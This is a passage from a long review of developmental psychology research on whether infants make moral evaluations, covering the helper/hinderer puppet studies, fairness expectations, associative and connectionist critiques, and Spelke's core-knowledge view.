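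A second experiment with 24 babies included the neutral character. When it appeared beside the hinderer, babies looked at it for 12.3 seconds and at the hinderer for 2.9. When it appeared beside the helper, they looked at the two almost equally (8.6 seconds for the neutral character and 8.2 for the helper). At three months, then, babies seem to avoid hinderers without being drawn to helpers. Hamlin and colleagues think this makes sense because adults also give more weight to bad news about others than to good news, and because overlooking a dangerous person is riskier than overlooking a kind one.

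The researchers went back to their 2007 videotapes of six-month-olds to justify treating longer looking as a sign of liking. Ten of the 11 babies on tape had looked longer at the helper before reaching for it. This is weaker support than it seems, because people of any age tend to look at what they are about to grab. Three-month-olds cannot grab the characters, so they may look longer at one because they like it or for some other reason.

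More recent work suggests that inconsistent behaviour easily disrupts these evaluations. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested 141 infants over video calls with recorded versions of the ball scenario. When the puppets behaved the same way every time, the 11-month-olds looked longer at the helper. In a second experiment, a puppet behaved one way four times and then the opposite way once. The infants favoured the nicer puppet in only one of the planned analyses, and they did not seem surprised by the change, so they may not have noticed it. When the inconsistent act came first, they showed no preference. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, 15- to 18-month-olds chose the nicer of two inconsistent characters. Real people are rarely as consistent as the puppets in the first experiment, so younger babies might find it hard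 to evaluate their relatives this way.

### Hitting, comforting and protecting

Hamlin and Tan (2020), in *The Emergence of Moral Responses and Sensitivity*, describe two experiments by the psychologist Yasuhiro Kanakogi and his colleagues that tested how infants respond to violence, rather than to someone helping another reach a goal. In the first, ten-month-olds watched one shape repeatedly hit another. They then reached for the victim, or a neutral shape, rather than the attacker. When the shapes made the same movements without touching, the infants chose at random. In the second, six-month-olds saw one bystander step in to stop an attack and another do nothing. They preferred the one that intervened, but not if the shapes lacked eyes or the interaction was not aggressive.

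Shapes that collide look different from shapes that don't, so babies might still be reacting to the sight of the blow. To rule this out, Buon, Jacob and colleagues (2014), in *Friend or Foe*, filmed two men. The first comforted a crying girl and pushed over a backpack, pretending to kick it. The second caressed the backpack and pushed over the girl, pretending to kick her. Both men made the same movements and facial expressions, so a viewer could tell them apart only by whom or what each had attacked. Ten-month-olds preferred the man who had comforted the girl.

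The researchers also questioned two-year-olds and got usable answers from 28. A puppet asked whether they liked each man, whether he was good or bad, and whether they wanted to play with him. On a scale from −1 to 1, they gave the man who attacked the girl an average of −0.19 and the man who comforted her −0.01. They disliked the first and were indifferent to the second, much as the three-month-olds had avoided the hinderer without seeking out the helper. Calling a man "bad" is closer to moral judgment than reaching for a toy. But the attacker left the girl in tears and the other man left her dancing, so the children may have judged the men partly by the state she ended up in.

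### What the helper knew

Adults judge people by their intentions as well as their actions. Hamlin gives the example of someone who hands chocolate to a person who hates it. The act looks the same either way, but it is a kind mistake if the giver doesn't know the person hates chocolate and unkind if the giver does.

She and four colleagues set up a similar situation for ten-month-olds. A puppet repeatedly picked up one of two toys and ignored the other, while two more puppets watched. Then doors blocked the way to both toys. One of the watching puppets lifted a door so that the first puppet could get the toy it liked, and the other lifted a door so that it could get only the toy it had ignored. Although the first puppet got a toy in both cases, the infants strongly preferred the puppet that had given it access to its favourite.

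In one further condition, the first puppet had only one toy to pick up at the start, so its choice revealed no preference. In another, the door-lifters were offstage while the puppet made its choices, so they could not have known which toy it liked. In both conditions the infants chose between the door-lifters at random. A baby who just liked to see the puppet grasp its usual toy should have preferred the same door-lifter even when the door-lifters had been offstage earlier. Hamlin concludes that infants evaluate others by what those others knew and intended. The babies may have used a simpler rule, giving credit only to characters who had been present when the preference became clear. Even so, they would be taking into account something about the helper that was not visible in the act of helping.

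Babies make a related distinction when an adult's actions affect them directly. Surian and colleagues cite several experiments in which infants reacted less badly to an adult who tried to give them a toy and failed than to one who teased them by holding it back. *Not Noble Savages after all*, by Wynn, Bloom and colleagues, describes a later version with 21-month-olds in which neither adult handed over a toy, one because she dropped it and the other because she would not let go. When the toddlers later got a toy and both adults asked for it, the toddlers tended to give it to the one who had tried. Since neither adult had delivered a toy, anyone looking only for a useful partner would have had little reason to favour either. The toddlers appear to have cared about the adults' willingness to give, as someone judging character would.

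Infants' understanding of goals may also be connected with later moral judgment. In a study by Beate Sodian and colleagues, babies who passed a test of this understanding at seven months were better five years later at judging acts by the intentions behind them. Nativists need evidence of such continuity because a moral core is supposed to last through life. But the test measured whether the babies understood what someone was reaching for, not whether they approved or disapproved of it. Children may keep this early understanding of other minds and build moral evaluation on it later.

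### Do babies want wrongdoers to suffer?

By eight months, babies' preference for a puppet depends on whom it treats well or badly. Hamlin, Wynn and colleagues (2011), in *How infants and toddlers react to antisocial others*, showed infants a puppet that had helped or hindered another, and then two more puppets, one of which treated the first well and the other badly. Five-month-olds preferred the nicer of these two whether the first puppet had helped or hindered. Eight-month-olds also preferred the nicer one when the first puppet had helped, but when it had hindered, they preferred the one that treated it badly.

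The age difference suggests that something develops between five and eight months, but Hamlin's 2013 review cites a later experiment in which five-month-olds already preferred characters who harmed hinderers. She argues that teaching cannot easily explain this, because most of the babies were first-borns who had presumably never seen anyone punished, and no one had encouraged them to admire punishment.

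It is harder to explain why they liked the nasty puppet. Hamlin considers two explanations. Babies might think that hinderers deserve to suffer, or they might dislike the hinderer and so like anyone who opposes it. She leans towards the second because of another experiment, in which babies first chose between graham crackers and green beans, and then met one puppet that shared their taste and one that did not. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Babies Prefer Individuals Who Harm Those That Aren’t Like Them*, almost all infants at 9 and 14 months preferred a character that harmed the puppet with different tastes to one that helped it. They preferred characters that helped the puppet with the same tastes just as strongly.

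A puppet that likes green beans has done nothing wrong, so nobody could think it deserved to suffer. If babies like those who harm hinderers through the same mechanism that makes them like those who harm puppets with different tastes, then that liking is not evidence of a sense of justice, and the word "retribution" in Hamlin's list of what cooperation requires is too strong. Babies would still be evaluating behaviour, because they must first dislike the hinderer for what it did to a stranger. But disliking bad behaviour and disliking different tastes would have similar effects, whereas adults usually try to keep the two separate.

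Toddlers will hand out rewards and penalties themselves. Medical Xpress (2011) reports a study in which 64 toddlers aged 21 months met a puppet that had helped and one that had harmed. An experimenter asked them to give a treat to one of the puppets or take a treat from one. They gave treats to the good puppet and took them from the bad one. Bloom, in *The Moral Life of Babies*, recalls a boy who took a treat from the "naughty" puppet, leaned over and smacked it on the head. Nobody had asked the boy to smack the puppet, but the experimenter had asked him to take a treat. A toddler who has to take a treat from one of two puppets will naturally choose the one he likes less, which does not mean that he would have punished it without being asked.

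Babies also have expectations about who will receive rewards and punishments. Surian and colleagues describe nine-month-olds who looked longer when a character rewarded an unfair distributor than when it rewarded a fair one. The infants also looked longer when the character hit the fair distributor with a stick than when it hit the unfair one. In an experiment by Talee Ziv and colleagues, toddlers could touch different parts of a screen to play recordings of praise, and they tended to praise the fair character. Because nobody made them choose, this is better evidence that toddlers want to reward good behaviour than the evidence from treats.

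### To each their due

Fairness gives nativists a second line of evidence. Surian and colleagues take their definition of justice from the *Institutes* of the Roman emperor Justinian, who described it as the constant will to give each person their due. From this they derive four features and ask whether infants are sensitive to them:

- **Impartiality:** people apply a rule without favouring anyone arbitrarily.
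- **Agency:** someone must be responsible for the outcome and someone must be affected by it. A flood can be terrible, but it can't be unfair.
- **Obligation:** people can demand justice and need not beg for it.
- **Conflicting claims:** questions of justice usually arise when people want incompatible things.

The first evidence for impartiality is that infants in Western laboratories generally seem to expect equal shares. They might just like or expect symmetry, so several experimenters added a condition in which they removed a screen or cover to reveal that one character already had more than the other. Infants did not look longer at this inequality, which nobody had brought about. They also lost interest in equality when lifeless objects replaced the recipients, which is Surian's evidence for the second feature, agency. Together these controls make a liking for symmetry an unlikely explanation.

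Toddlers do not expect equal shares in every case. In an experiment by Stephanie Sloane, Baillargeon and David Premack, a woman asked two people to tidy up and later rewarded both equally, although only one had done the work. Toddlers expected the reward to match the effort, but not when the woman had no way of knowing who had worked. They also notice unequal treatment when the result is the same. In another experiment, two puppets asked for help with a box. One helper attended to both after the same delay, while the other helped one immediately and made the second ask three or five times. Toddlers looked longer at the unequal treatment, although both puppets eventually got help.

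Infants' expectations of fairness also depend on what they have seen a character do before. In one of Surian's studies, infants expected a character that had helped someone to divide things fairly, but did not expect this of a character that had hindered someone. Baillargeon's group found something similar in 25-month-olds. These results suggest that infants form a general impression of a character, which would explain why several kinds of good behaviour attract them.

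Researchers agree less about whether babies prefer fair characters than about whether they expect fairness. In 2011, Alessandra Geraci and Surian showed infants one character that gave two recipients a disc each and another that gave both discs to one recipient. Sixteen-month-olds reached for the fair character, but ten-month-olds did not. Woo and Hamlin concluded from this and similar findings that the preference for fairness appears only in the second year, well after the preference for helpers. Surian disagrees, citing newer experiments from his own circle in which characters tried to distribute things fairly or unfairly and failed. Nine-month-olds chose the character that had tried to be fair, and four-month-olds looked at it longer. If these results hold up, babies judge whether a character means to be fair before they can sit up by themselves. It is odd, though, that ten-month-olds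 showed no such preference in the simpler version, where the distributors succeeded, and other laboratories need to repeat the work.

Infants also accept, and sometimes expect, partiality. When there is not enough for everyone, toddlers expect a distributor to favour its own group. They look longer when a distributor gives more to a subordinate character than to a dominant one, perhaps because they expect the powerful to get more, or because they are waiting to see how the dominant one will react. Surian and colleagues suggest that the inherited principle might be to treat like cases alike, with children learning from experience which similarities matter.

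The evidence for obligation is weakest. Infants link fairness with reward and praise, but Surian and colleagues point out that people also reward those they like and punish those they want to control, without thinking that anyone has broken a duty. The link with praise is also inconsistent, because 15-month-olds looked longer at the unfair character when they heard praise, while 13-month-olds did so when they heard scolding. To get firmer evidence, Surian and colleagues propose testing how infants react when people do their duty or more than their duty. Other researchers hold that only explicit judgments and protests can reveal a sense of obligation. Surian and colleagues reply that this still leaves unexplained how toddlers learn what words such as "good" and "should" mean, and they suggest that an early concept of justice helps. A 2019 experiment that Surian helped to run only partly supports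 this idea, because toddlers connected the word "good" with helpers but not with fair distributors. Surian and colleagues found no direct evidence for the fourth feature, conflicting claims.

### Not noble savages

Wynn and Bloom, who helped start this research, warn against a flattering reading of it. Wynn and colleagues argue that babies are choosy from the start, whereas other psychologists had described young children as indiscriminate altruists who become choosy only as they learn about the world. Babies look longer at faces of the race they see most often, and they prefer people who speak their own language without a foreign accent. In one experiment, babies under a year old chose between two colours of mitten and then watched two puppets choose. More than 80% reached for the puppet that had chosen the same colour as they had.

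Familiarity affects how much children help as well as whom they like. Before many experiments on helping, the child and the experimenter play together for a few minutes, for example rolling a ball back and forth. When the experimenter offers only a friendly greeting, children help about half as much. Wynn and colleagues suspect that children would hardly help a complete stranger.

Infants often accept a small treat from a nice character over a larger one from a mean character, but when the difference is extreme, they take the larger treat. This helps the nativist case because it shows that babies' preference for nice characters is strong enough for them to give up a larger treat. It also shows that the preference is far from a rule against dealing with wrongdoers.

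Older children can be very selfish. When children under seven could choose either two prizes each or two for themselves and one for another child, most chose the unequal split, although they would have received two prizes either way. Many even preferred one prize for themselves and none for the other child to two prizes each, giving up a prize to come out ahead. Six- to eight-year-olds often divided four toys evenly with another child but kept the two best, so they evidently knew what fairness required, or at least what it was supposed to look like.

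Wynn and colleagues still believe that morality has an innate basis. But they think that much of what people admire in adult morality, such as concern for strangers, comes from culture and reasoning, which sometimes let people overcome their early biases. On this view, the moral core is more like a guide to choosing allies than a conscience. Hamlin similarly told Medical Xpress that infants' responses reflect mechanisms for choosing social alliances that are rooted in self-preservation. This fits theories of partner choice well, because our ancestors gained more from finding good allies than from being just to everyone, but it is harder to square with the idea that babies already have an impartial sense of right and wrong.

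### From early to evolved

Woo, Tan and Hamlin (2022), quoted by Surian and colleagues, define the moral core as "primitive abilities to understand and evaluate morally relevant actions". They argue that evolution is the best explanation for the evidence of these abilities. Babies favour good characters in stories about hills, boxes, balls, blows and strawberries. These stories have few movements in common, so a liking for some particular sight is unlikely to explain all the results. Babies also show these preferences before they have had much chance to learn, and in ways that resemble adult judgment. Natural selection could have favoured such abilities because people who could identify good partners would have done better than people who could not.

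Hamlin and Tan explain why the abilities should appear so early by drawing on Hawkes and Hrdy's idea that babies had to find willing carers among several adults. This explanation is more specific than a general appeal to cooperation, which would fit an ability that matured at age ten. However, a three-month-old cannot move towards a kinder adult. At most it can smile at her or cry when someone else picks it up, and nobody has measured how much this affected babies' survival.

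The argument that infants' preferences are not learned is strongest for the hill experiment. Three-month-olds can barely grasp an object and have never climbed anything, so if they dislike a character for stopping a climb, they cannot have learned to do so from their own failed attempts. But Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom acknowledge research suggesting that babies of this age understand an action's goal only after performing it themselves. If that is right, the three-month-olds may not have understood that the climber wanted to reach the top, in which case their looking needs another explanation.

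A wider difficulty is that the most impressive abilities were not found in the youngest babies. At three months, the evidence from the hill experiments consists of where a few dozen babies looked. Ten-month-olds showed sensitivity to what a helper knew, and toddlers showed expectations about merit. *Moral Babies* (2025), a handbook chapter that calls the evidence for early moral distinctions highly compelling, places many of the findings between 8 and 12 months and only some as early as three months. By eight months, babies have watched their families for thousands of hours. The chapter therefore leaves open how far early learning guides their preferences, and whether the norms they seem to recognise are moral or just expectations about how people usually behave.

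Nativists can reply that nobody has shown how thousands of hours of ordinary family life would teach a baby to excuse a helper's ignorance or to side against a hinderer. That is a fair challenge to theories of learning, but it is not evidence that the abilities are unlearned. Surian and colleagues say their findings offer only initial support for a core concept of justice. Researchers would have to find the richer abilities in much younger babies to connect the two halves of the argument, and some have begun to test infants only a few days old.

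## Whether infants respond to movement and association instead of helping

Babies may prefer the helper because of simple association, a kind of learning also found in rats and pigeons. If a rattle sounds whenever a blue square is on stage, a baby who enjoys rattles may come to like the square without knowing what it did, or even that it did anything. In the same way, a baby may come to like or dislike a character because something pleasant or unpleasant happens beside it. If association fully explains the preference, a baby who reaches for the helper has not judged either character's behavior.

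### A collision and a bounce

Damian Scarf and three colleagues at the University of Otago in New Zealand noticed that in the videos of the 2007 hill experiment, the climber collided with both the helper and the hinderer, and bounced up and down after reaching the top. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association*, they proposed that babies like the bounce more than they dislike the collision.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a collision counts as −1 and a bounce as +2, and a baby's liking for a character moves towards the total for the trials in which it appears. Liking then moves towards +1 for the helper and −1 for the hinderer, and stays at 0 for a neutral character that touches nobody. The 2007 infants also ranked the helper first, the neutral character second and the hinderer last. If three-month-olds enjoy the bounce only half as much, the helper and the neutral character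 tie at 0 and the hinderer is still at −1, which matches where the three-month-olds looked. Scarf and colleagues suggested this kind of explanation instead of Hamlin's idea that young babies give more weight to bad behaviour. But nobody had measured how much babies of either age enjoy the bounce, so it is an extra assumption that younger babies enjoy it less.

The researchers tested their idea on ten-month-olds by changing whether and where the climber bounced. In the first experiment, with eight infants, the climber stood still after the helper pushed it to the top, and a neutral character followed the same path without touching the climber. In the second, the researchers split 48 infants into three groups of 16. One group saw the climber bounce at the top after being helped, another saw it bounce at the bottom after being hindered, and the third saw it bounce in both places. The helper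 pushed the climber up the hill in every version, so infants who value helping should always have chosen the helper.

| Where the climber bounced | Choice | Prediction from association | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Helper or neutral character | Neutral character | 7 of 8 chose the neutral character |
| Top | Helper or hinderer | Helper | 12 of 16 chose the helper |
| Bottom | Helper or hinderer | Hinderer | 12 of 16 chose the hinderer |
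| Both | Helper or hinderer | No preference | 8 of 16 chose the helper |

The groups were small, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only deviations in the predicted direction. On a two-tailed test, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Comparing the top and bottom groups gives stronger evidence. If the position of the bounce made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about once in 80 experiments.

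It is less clear that the infants responded to the bounce only as a sight or sound. Adults who see a character jump up and down at the end of a journey tend to think it is pleased. Woo and Spelke (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, point out that infants may think so too, and prefer whoever seems to have made the climber happy. A baby might then choose the hinderer because the climber seemed happy to be back at the bottom, which would be a social preference but not a preference for helping.

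### Where the climber was looking

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom replied that the climber in the New Zealand study may not have seemed to want to climb. Its pupils were loose, so it looked downhill much of the time. It moved up and down at the same fast speed, without appearing to struggle or fall. It also kept rising between the helper's bumps, as though it could climb alone, and started down before the hinderer touched it. Infants who didn't see that the climber had a goal would not have seen the other characters as helping or hindering it, and might have relied on the bounce because they had no other basis for choosing.

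Hamlin tested this reply on infants aged 6 to 11 months in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, published in January 2015. In the first experiment, 24 infants watched the 2007 films and 24 watched the films Scarf's team had published. The climber bounced at the top in both. Twenty infants in the first group chose the helper but only nine in the second did, so a bounce was not enough to make the helper attractive. However, the films differed in several ways besides the climber's gaze. The helper in Scarf's films was also always a red triangle and the hinderer a yellow square, so a liking for yellow or for squares could have reduced the number of infants in the second group who chose the helper.

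Hamlin made new films for the second experiment, in which the climber always slowed as it rose and reached the top or bottom only when pushed. In the films shown to 25 infants, the climber's eyes pointed uphill and it never bounced. In those shown to another 25, its eyes were loose and it bounced after being helped. If bouncing determines infants' choices, the second group should have favoured the helper and the first group should not. Instead, 19 of the 25 infants in the first group chose the helper, compared with 12 of the 25 in the second.

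Hamlin's experiment is good evidence that infants can prefer the helper without a bounce, and it makes Scarf's explanation of the original result unlikely. The evidence that gaze matters is weaker. Hamlin's test of the difference between the groups gives a *p* value of 0.04, while Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative with small groups, gives about 0.08. The two groups also differed in both gaze and bounce, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Even a real effect of gaze might have a low-level explanation. People and animals usually face the way they are moving, but a climber with its eyes fixed uphill moves backwards when the hinderer pushes it down, and infants may dislike watching this.

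Hamlin's explanation of the New Zealand results is also incomplete. If infants rely on the bounce when the climber's goal is unclear, those who saw a loose-eyed climber bounce at the top should have preferred the helper, but only 21 of 49 did across the two experiments. Scarf's results may therefore have been due to chance, or the bounce may have been more attractive on a live stage in New Zealand than on a television in Vancouver. Neither team ran the most useful test, in which the climber would gaze clearly uphill but the bounce would come only after hindering, so that the two theories predicted opposite choices.

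Other simple preferences, such as one for upward movement, have not explained infants' choices any better. In the 37-laboratory study *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 55.85% of infants chose a character that pushed a lifeless object up a hill over one that pushed it down, which did not differ from chance.

### What a network can learn

Deon Benton and Lapan developed the associative approach further in 2022 with a connectionist account of infants' social evaluations. Benton's *How infants learn about people and object causal action* (2023) also gives an associative account of how infants learn what people and objects can cause.

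A connectionist network is a computer model made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Some units might stand for what the infant sees, such as a blue square or an upward push, and others for what happens next. On each trial, the network predicts what will follow, compares the prediction with what happens, and adjusts the strengths of the connections slightly to reduce the error. After enough trials, the blue square alone leads the network to predict a pleasant event.

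Such a network can develop a preference without anyone programming it to value helping, but the programmer still decides what the input units represent. If one unit represents "moves the climber where it is trying to go", the programmer has already supplied much of the understanding that nativists attribute to babies, and the network only has to learn a preference for it. If the units represent only shapes, directions and sounds, the network has to learn each story separately, because an upward push and a returned ball share few of those features. A network that makes the same choices as infants shows that association could produce those choices from the network's inputs, but researchers would still need to find out whether infants receive the same inputs.

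Simple learning rules also predict how babies will respond to characters that behave inconsistently. Suppose that a baby's liking for a character starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the way towards +1 each time the character helps, or towards −1 each time it hinders. After four trials each, a reliable helper stands at 0.59 and a reliable hinderer at −0.59, a gap of 1.18. If one character instead hinders once and then helps four times, while another hinders five times, they end at 0.51 and −0.67. The first trial has lowered both scores by 0.08, so the gap is still 1.18. The two gaps would also be equal if the fraction were something other than a fifth. A baby who learned this way should therefore find it as easy to choose between the second pair of characters as between the first.

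Infants do not seem to follow the association rule. When Woo, Tsang and Hamlin showed 11-month-olds consistent characters in the ball scenario, 22 of 24 looked longer at the helper. When one character's first act didn't match its later ones, only 35 of 69 looked longer at the nicer character. The rule also predicts a smaller gap (0.94) if the odd act comes last, but infants did no worse in that case, with 27 of 48 looking longer at the nicer character.

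The association theory could still fit the result in two ways. Infants may learn more from the first trials, when they are most attentive. In the third experiment, their average looking time fell from 13.6 seconds on a character's first trial to 11.4 on its second. The consistent characters had also taken turns, which may have made them easier to compare, whereas each inconsistent character performed all its trials in a row. But the result doesn't favour the nativists either, because a baby who can judge character should still be able to do so when one act in five doesn't match the rest.

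### Stories without a bounce

Scarf and colleagues expected that similar perceptual events would explain infants' choices in the ball and box scenarios, but they did not test this. Woo and Spelke point out that in all three stories, the helper's movements resemble those of the character in need. The helper moves up the hill with the climber, lifts the lid with the puppet at the box, or sends a ball sideways after it has rolled sideways. The hinderer moves against the other character or away from it. Babies prefer people who imitate them or move in time with them, so they may like the helper for joining in. Infants are unlikely to be responding to matching movements alone, because they had no preference in the experiments where the puppets moved in the same way with a mechanical claw. But they might still like a puppet that joins in with another living thing.

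Woo and Spelke designed an experiment to separate helping from joining in. A toy bear repeatedly tried to open one of two boxes. Two rabbits took turns helping it lift the lid, and the bear then grasped the toy inside. Next, a pair of hands swapped the toys between the boxes. One rabbit opened the box the bear had tried to open, and the other opened the box that now held the toy the bear had grasped. In these last scenes, each rabbit acted alone and the film stopped before the bear could react, so the infants saw neither coordinated movement nor a happy bear.

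Of 24 toddlers aged 15 months, 21 reached for the rabbit that had opened the box containing the toy, while 20 of 24 eight-month-olds reached for the rabbit that had opened the original box. Woo and Spelke had predicted this difference from earlier research on how children understand other people's plans. By 15 months, children realise that someone who opens a box usually wants what is inside, while younger infants tend to think the person just wants the box open. A later experiment with both age groups reproduced the difference.

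The toddlers' choice is hard to explain by imitation, because the rabbit they preferred had opened a box that the bear had ignored. Imitation could explain the eight-month-olds' choice, as Woo and Spelke recognise. Association could explain both results if the toddlers connected the pleasant sight of the bear grasping its toy with the toy, and then with the rabbit that uncovered it, while the younger infants connected the same sight with the box. But this leaves unexplained why infants would connect the sight with the box at eight months and with the toy at 15 months. Infants' understanding of goals explains this change, and evidence from other experiments supports that explanation.

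In Buon and colleagues' films of two men, a girl and a backpack, the men comforted equally often and attacked equally often. A baby who only added up the pleasant and unpleasant events around each man would have no preference, but the ten-month-olds had one. An associationist could reply that the girl's mood at the end affects babies most. Researchers could test this by showing her with the same expression at the end of both films.

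Experiments on fairness are less like the hill experiment. In *Generalizing across moral sub-domains*, Gill and Sommerville (2023) showed infants aged 14 to 27 months a character that helped or hindered another, and then showed the same character dividing things between two recipients. Infants who had seen it help looked longer when it divided them unfairly. Helping someone reach a goal looks very different from sharing things out, so infants cannot have connected the two by a common movement. They may have found both helping and equal shares pleasant, and been surprised when a pleasant character did something unpleasant. But this assumes that infants already like equal shares between strangers, which also needs explaining. They could have learned to like them by 14 months. Association would then explain why infants link helping with fairness, but it would not show that they ignore either.

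### When taking a ball is the right thing to do

The strongest evidence against simple association comes from experiments in which infants like or dislike the same act depending on whom it affects. Hamlin (2014), in *Context-dependent social evaluation in 4.5-month-old human infants*, habituated babies to the box scenario, with one pig helping a cow and another hindering it. One of the pigs then played with a ball and dropped it. One tiger gave the ball back, and another ran off with it. When the pig had been the helper, 25 of 28 babies chose the tiger that returned the ball, and when it had been the hinderer, 21 of 27 chose the tiger that took it.

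Adding up separate associations cannot produce this reversal. If taking a ball is unpleasant to watch, that should count against the taker no matter who loses the ball. Disliking the pig should not make the taker more appealing either, since both tigers interacted with the same pig. The baby has to combine the event with its feelings about the character, so that an unpleasant event becomes welcome when it happens to a character the baby dislikes. A network that connects inputs directly to outputs cannot represent such a rule. A network with a layer of units in between can, but it would have to learn the rule from examples, and these babies saw only one ball returned and one taken. They must have had the rule before the experiment, whether from birth or from their first few months at home.

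Scarf and colleagues explained an earlier version of this experiment, with older infants, differently. They suggested that infants prefer characters whose scenes keep the same emotional tone. A hinderer first appears in an unpleasant scene, so a second unpleasant scene matches it. Hamlin tested this by having the cow hinder one of the pigs, which then dropped the ball. This pig had also been in an unpleasant scene, but it had done nothing wrong. If babies prefer matching scenes, they should favour the tiger that took the pig's ball, but 18 of 27 chose the one that gave it back. That majority could easily be due to chance, although these babies' choices differed clearly from those of babies who had watched the hinderer lose its ball (*p* = 0.001).

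Matching may still have some influence, because babies chose the giver less often when the pig was a victim than when it was a helper (67% against 89%). Hamlin suggests that babies might instead partly blame victims for their treatment, as adults and young children sometimes do, but this explanation needs an extra assumption just as much as Scarf's does. Hamlin also stopped the first experiment with 28 babies in one group and 27 in the other, instead of the planned 32 in each, to meet the deadline for a special issue of the journal.

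Nativists also have to explain why five-month-olds in the earlier version favoured the giver even when a hinderer lost the ball, with only two of 16 choosing the taker. Those babies had seen the pigs at the box just once each, and Hamlin attributes their choices to limited memory. The later experiment tested this reasonable assumption by showing the box scenario many more times. Other laboratories need to test whether babies this young make these choices reliably.

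### How much a baby has to understand

Nativist explanations also differ in how much they assume infants understand. In *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013) propose that infants represent what the character in need wants and believes, and also that the helper wants that character to get its wish. A simpler account is that infants could notice what a character is trying to do and like whoever makes it happen, without considering the helper's intentions. Most of the hill, ball and box results fit both accounts equally well. The experiment with doors and toys better supports the richer account, because infants chose at random when the door-lifters could not have known which toy the puppet liked.

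Even the simpler account requires infants to recognise the goal. Five-month-olds preferred the helper in the original box experiment, although infants of that age do not usually understand that someone who opens a box wants the toy inside. Nativists could say that the infants understood only the wish to open the box. A helper may also make the plan easier to follow, because one puppet opens the box and the other takes the toy. Woo and Spelke's results with eight-month-olds are evidence against this second explanation, since those infants had repeatedly watched rabbits help the bear and still seemed to care more about the box.

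Hamlin also needs to explain why infants showed no preference between the helper and the hinderer when the climber had loose eyes, even though it still struggled upwards and fell back. To do so, Hamlin has to assume that infants rely more on a character's eyes than on its movements to work out what it wants.

Recordings of brain activity have not settled how much infants understand. In *Examining the Robustness of Neural Correlates of Infants' Sociomoral Evaluations* (2025), Soleimani, Tan and colleagues showed 36 six-month-olds and 37 twelve-month-olds the box scenario, then pictures of the helper and the hinderer. A brain response called the P400, which researchers associate with seeing others' actions as directed at goals, was larger for the hinderer. A response associated with attention did not differ between the two characters. Soleimani and colleagues conclude that infants process the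 difference between the characters socially.

But Scarf's theory is about liking, not attention, and a puppet that babies had come to dislike by association might also produce a different social response. Other researchers had found a larger P400 for the helper in the hill scenario, so it is unclear what the direction of the difference means. Soleimani and colleagues also looked for a pattern of brain activity linked to wanting to approach or avoid something, and found no difference between helping and hindering, although one would most expect a difference in this activity if infants were evaluating what they saw.

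## Whether infants track social relationships instead of moral worth

A party guest who sees a man carry a woman's heavy bag might conclude that he is kind, or that the two are friends. Kindness would probably lead him to carry a stranger's bag too, which friendship might not. Babies who watch one shape push another up a hill could draw either conclusion, but only the one about kindness comes close to a moral judgment. Several developmental psychologists now think that infants see the characters as social beings and work out who is connected to whom, but do not judge anyone good or bad. On this view, infants still do more than associate characters with pleasant or unpleasant events.

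### Acting on things and engaging with people

The Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks that young infants cannot recognize an action as helping. In *What Babies Know* (2022), she argues that humans have six innate systems of core knowledge, for objects, places, numbers, forms, agents and social beings. Her *Précis of What Babies Know* explains that the agent system represents people as pursuing goals by acting on the world, while the social system represents them as sharing attention and feelings, for example when they imitate or comfort each other. Spelke thinks these two systems compete for a young infant's attention, so the infant sees a movement as a goal-directed action or as a social gesture, but not as both.

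Some of her evidence comes from how infants respond to people who handle objects. Nine-month-olds smile at someone who imitates their aimless gestures, but not at someone who imitates what they do with a toy. Ten-month-olds accept objects more readily from people whose speech or singing suggests they belong to the infant's social world. Younger infants take objects from anyone and show no understanding of gifts.

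Helping, like giving, is both social and goal-directed, because the helper acts on the world for someone else's sake. Spelke therefore expects infants younger than about ten months not to recognize it. In the hill experiment, they might just prefer the character that imitates the climber. In experiments by Lindsey Powell and Heather Kosakowski, four-month-olds watched two characters respond to a third. One imitated it, and the other did something different. The infants later looked longer at the imitator. Infants also expect imitators to approach those they have copied. Copying a gesture is not morally good, but infants seem to treat it as a sign of a social connection.

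Spelke thinks language helps infants combine the two systems. An adult who says "Look, a duck" invites the baby to share an experience and also refers to an object. Infants may learn from such phrases that people can act on objects and engage with someone at the same time. Older infants could then understand helping, but with a concept they had built during their first year.

### Can young infants see a social goal?

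Hamlin (2023), in *Core morality?*, replies that young infants already understand social goals and intentions. In the 2007 hill experiment, for example, six-month-olds preferred the helper to a neutral character that moved uphill in the same way, so they were not simply choosing an imitator. In a later study by Tan and Hamlin, the infants who preferred the helper were those who had looked towards the hilltop while the climber struggled, as if they understood where it wanted to go. Woo and Spelke also found that eight-month-olds preferred the rabbit that opened the box the bear had tried to open, which is earlier than Spelke's theory allows.

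Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, accepts that some young infants favour helpers who are not imitating anyone, but doubts that they recognise help. The infants may see the helper as a better agent because it finishes what the other character could not. They may also find helpers interesting because helpers sometimes act on objects and sometimes engage with others.

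The idea of a better agent explains many of the hill and box results, since the helper completes the action and the hinderer undoes it. It does not explain why Hamlin's four-and-a-half-month-olds favoured a tiger that ran off with a ball when the ball's owner had earlier hindered someone, because the tiger completed nobody's action. To prefer the tiger, the babies apparently had to connect what it did with the owner's earlier behaviour, and both events involved objects and other characters. If other laboratories confirm the result, it will be hard to reconcile with the claim that the two systems cannot yet work together.

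Spelke gives two reasons for thinking that moral evaluation is learned. The first is that infants' evaluations develop gradually, with negative ones often appearing before positive ones. But an ability that appears gradually may be maturing rather than being learned. The second is that moral judgment depends on intentions, which an observer cannot see. Someone who pushes a climber uphill may want to help, or may want the climber out of the way, and Spelke thinks core knowledge is too close to perception to distinguish the two. Even if this is right, it shows only that moral evaluation lies outside core knowledge as Spelke defines it. Infants might have some other unlearned way of evaluating people.

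Revencu and Csibra (2023), in *The missing link between core knowledge and language*, accept Spelke's core systems but argue against the claim that infants use language to develop a new conception of other people. If they are right, something else must explain the change that Spelke sees at around ten months. Some deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign invent their own signs, and they could provide a test. Spelke concedes that if these children come to understand gift-giving as their signs develop, then having a language matters, whether it is learned or invented.

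### Taking on someone else's goals

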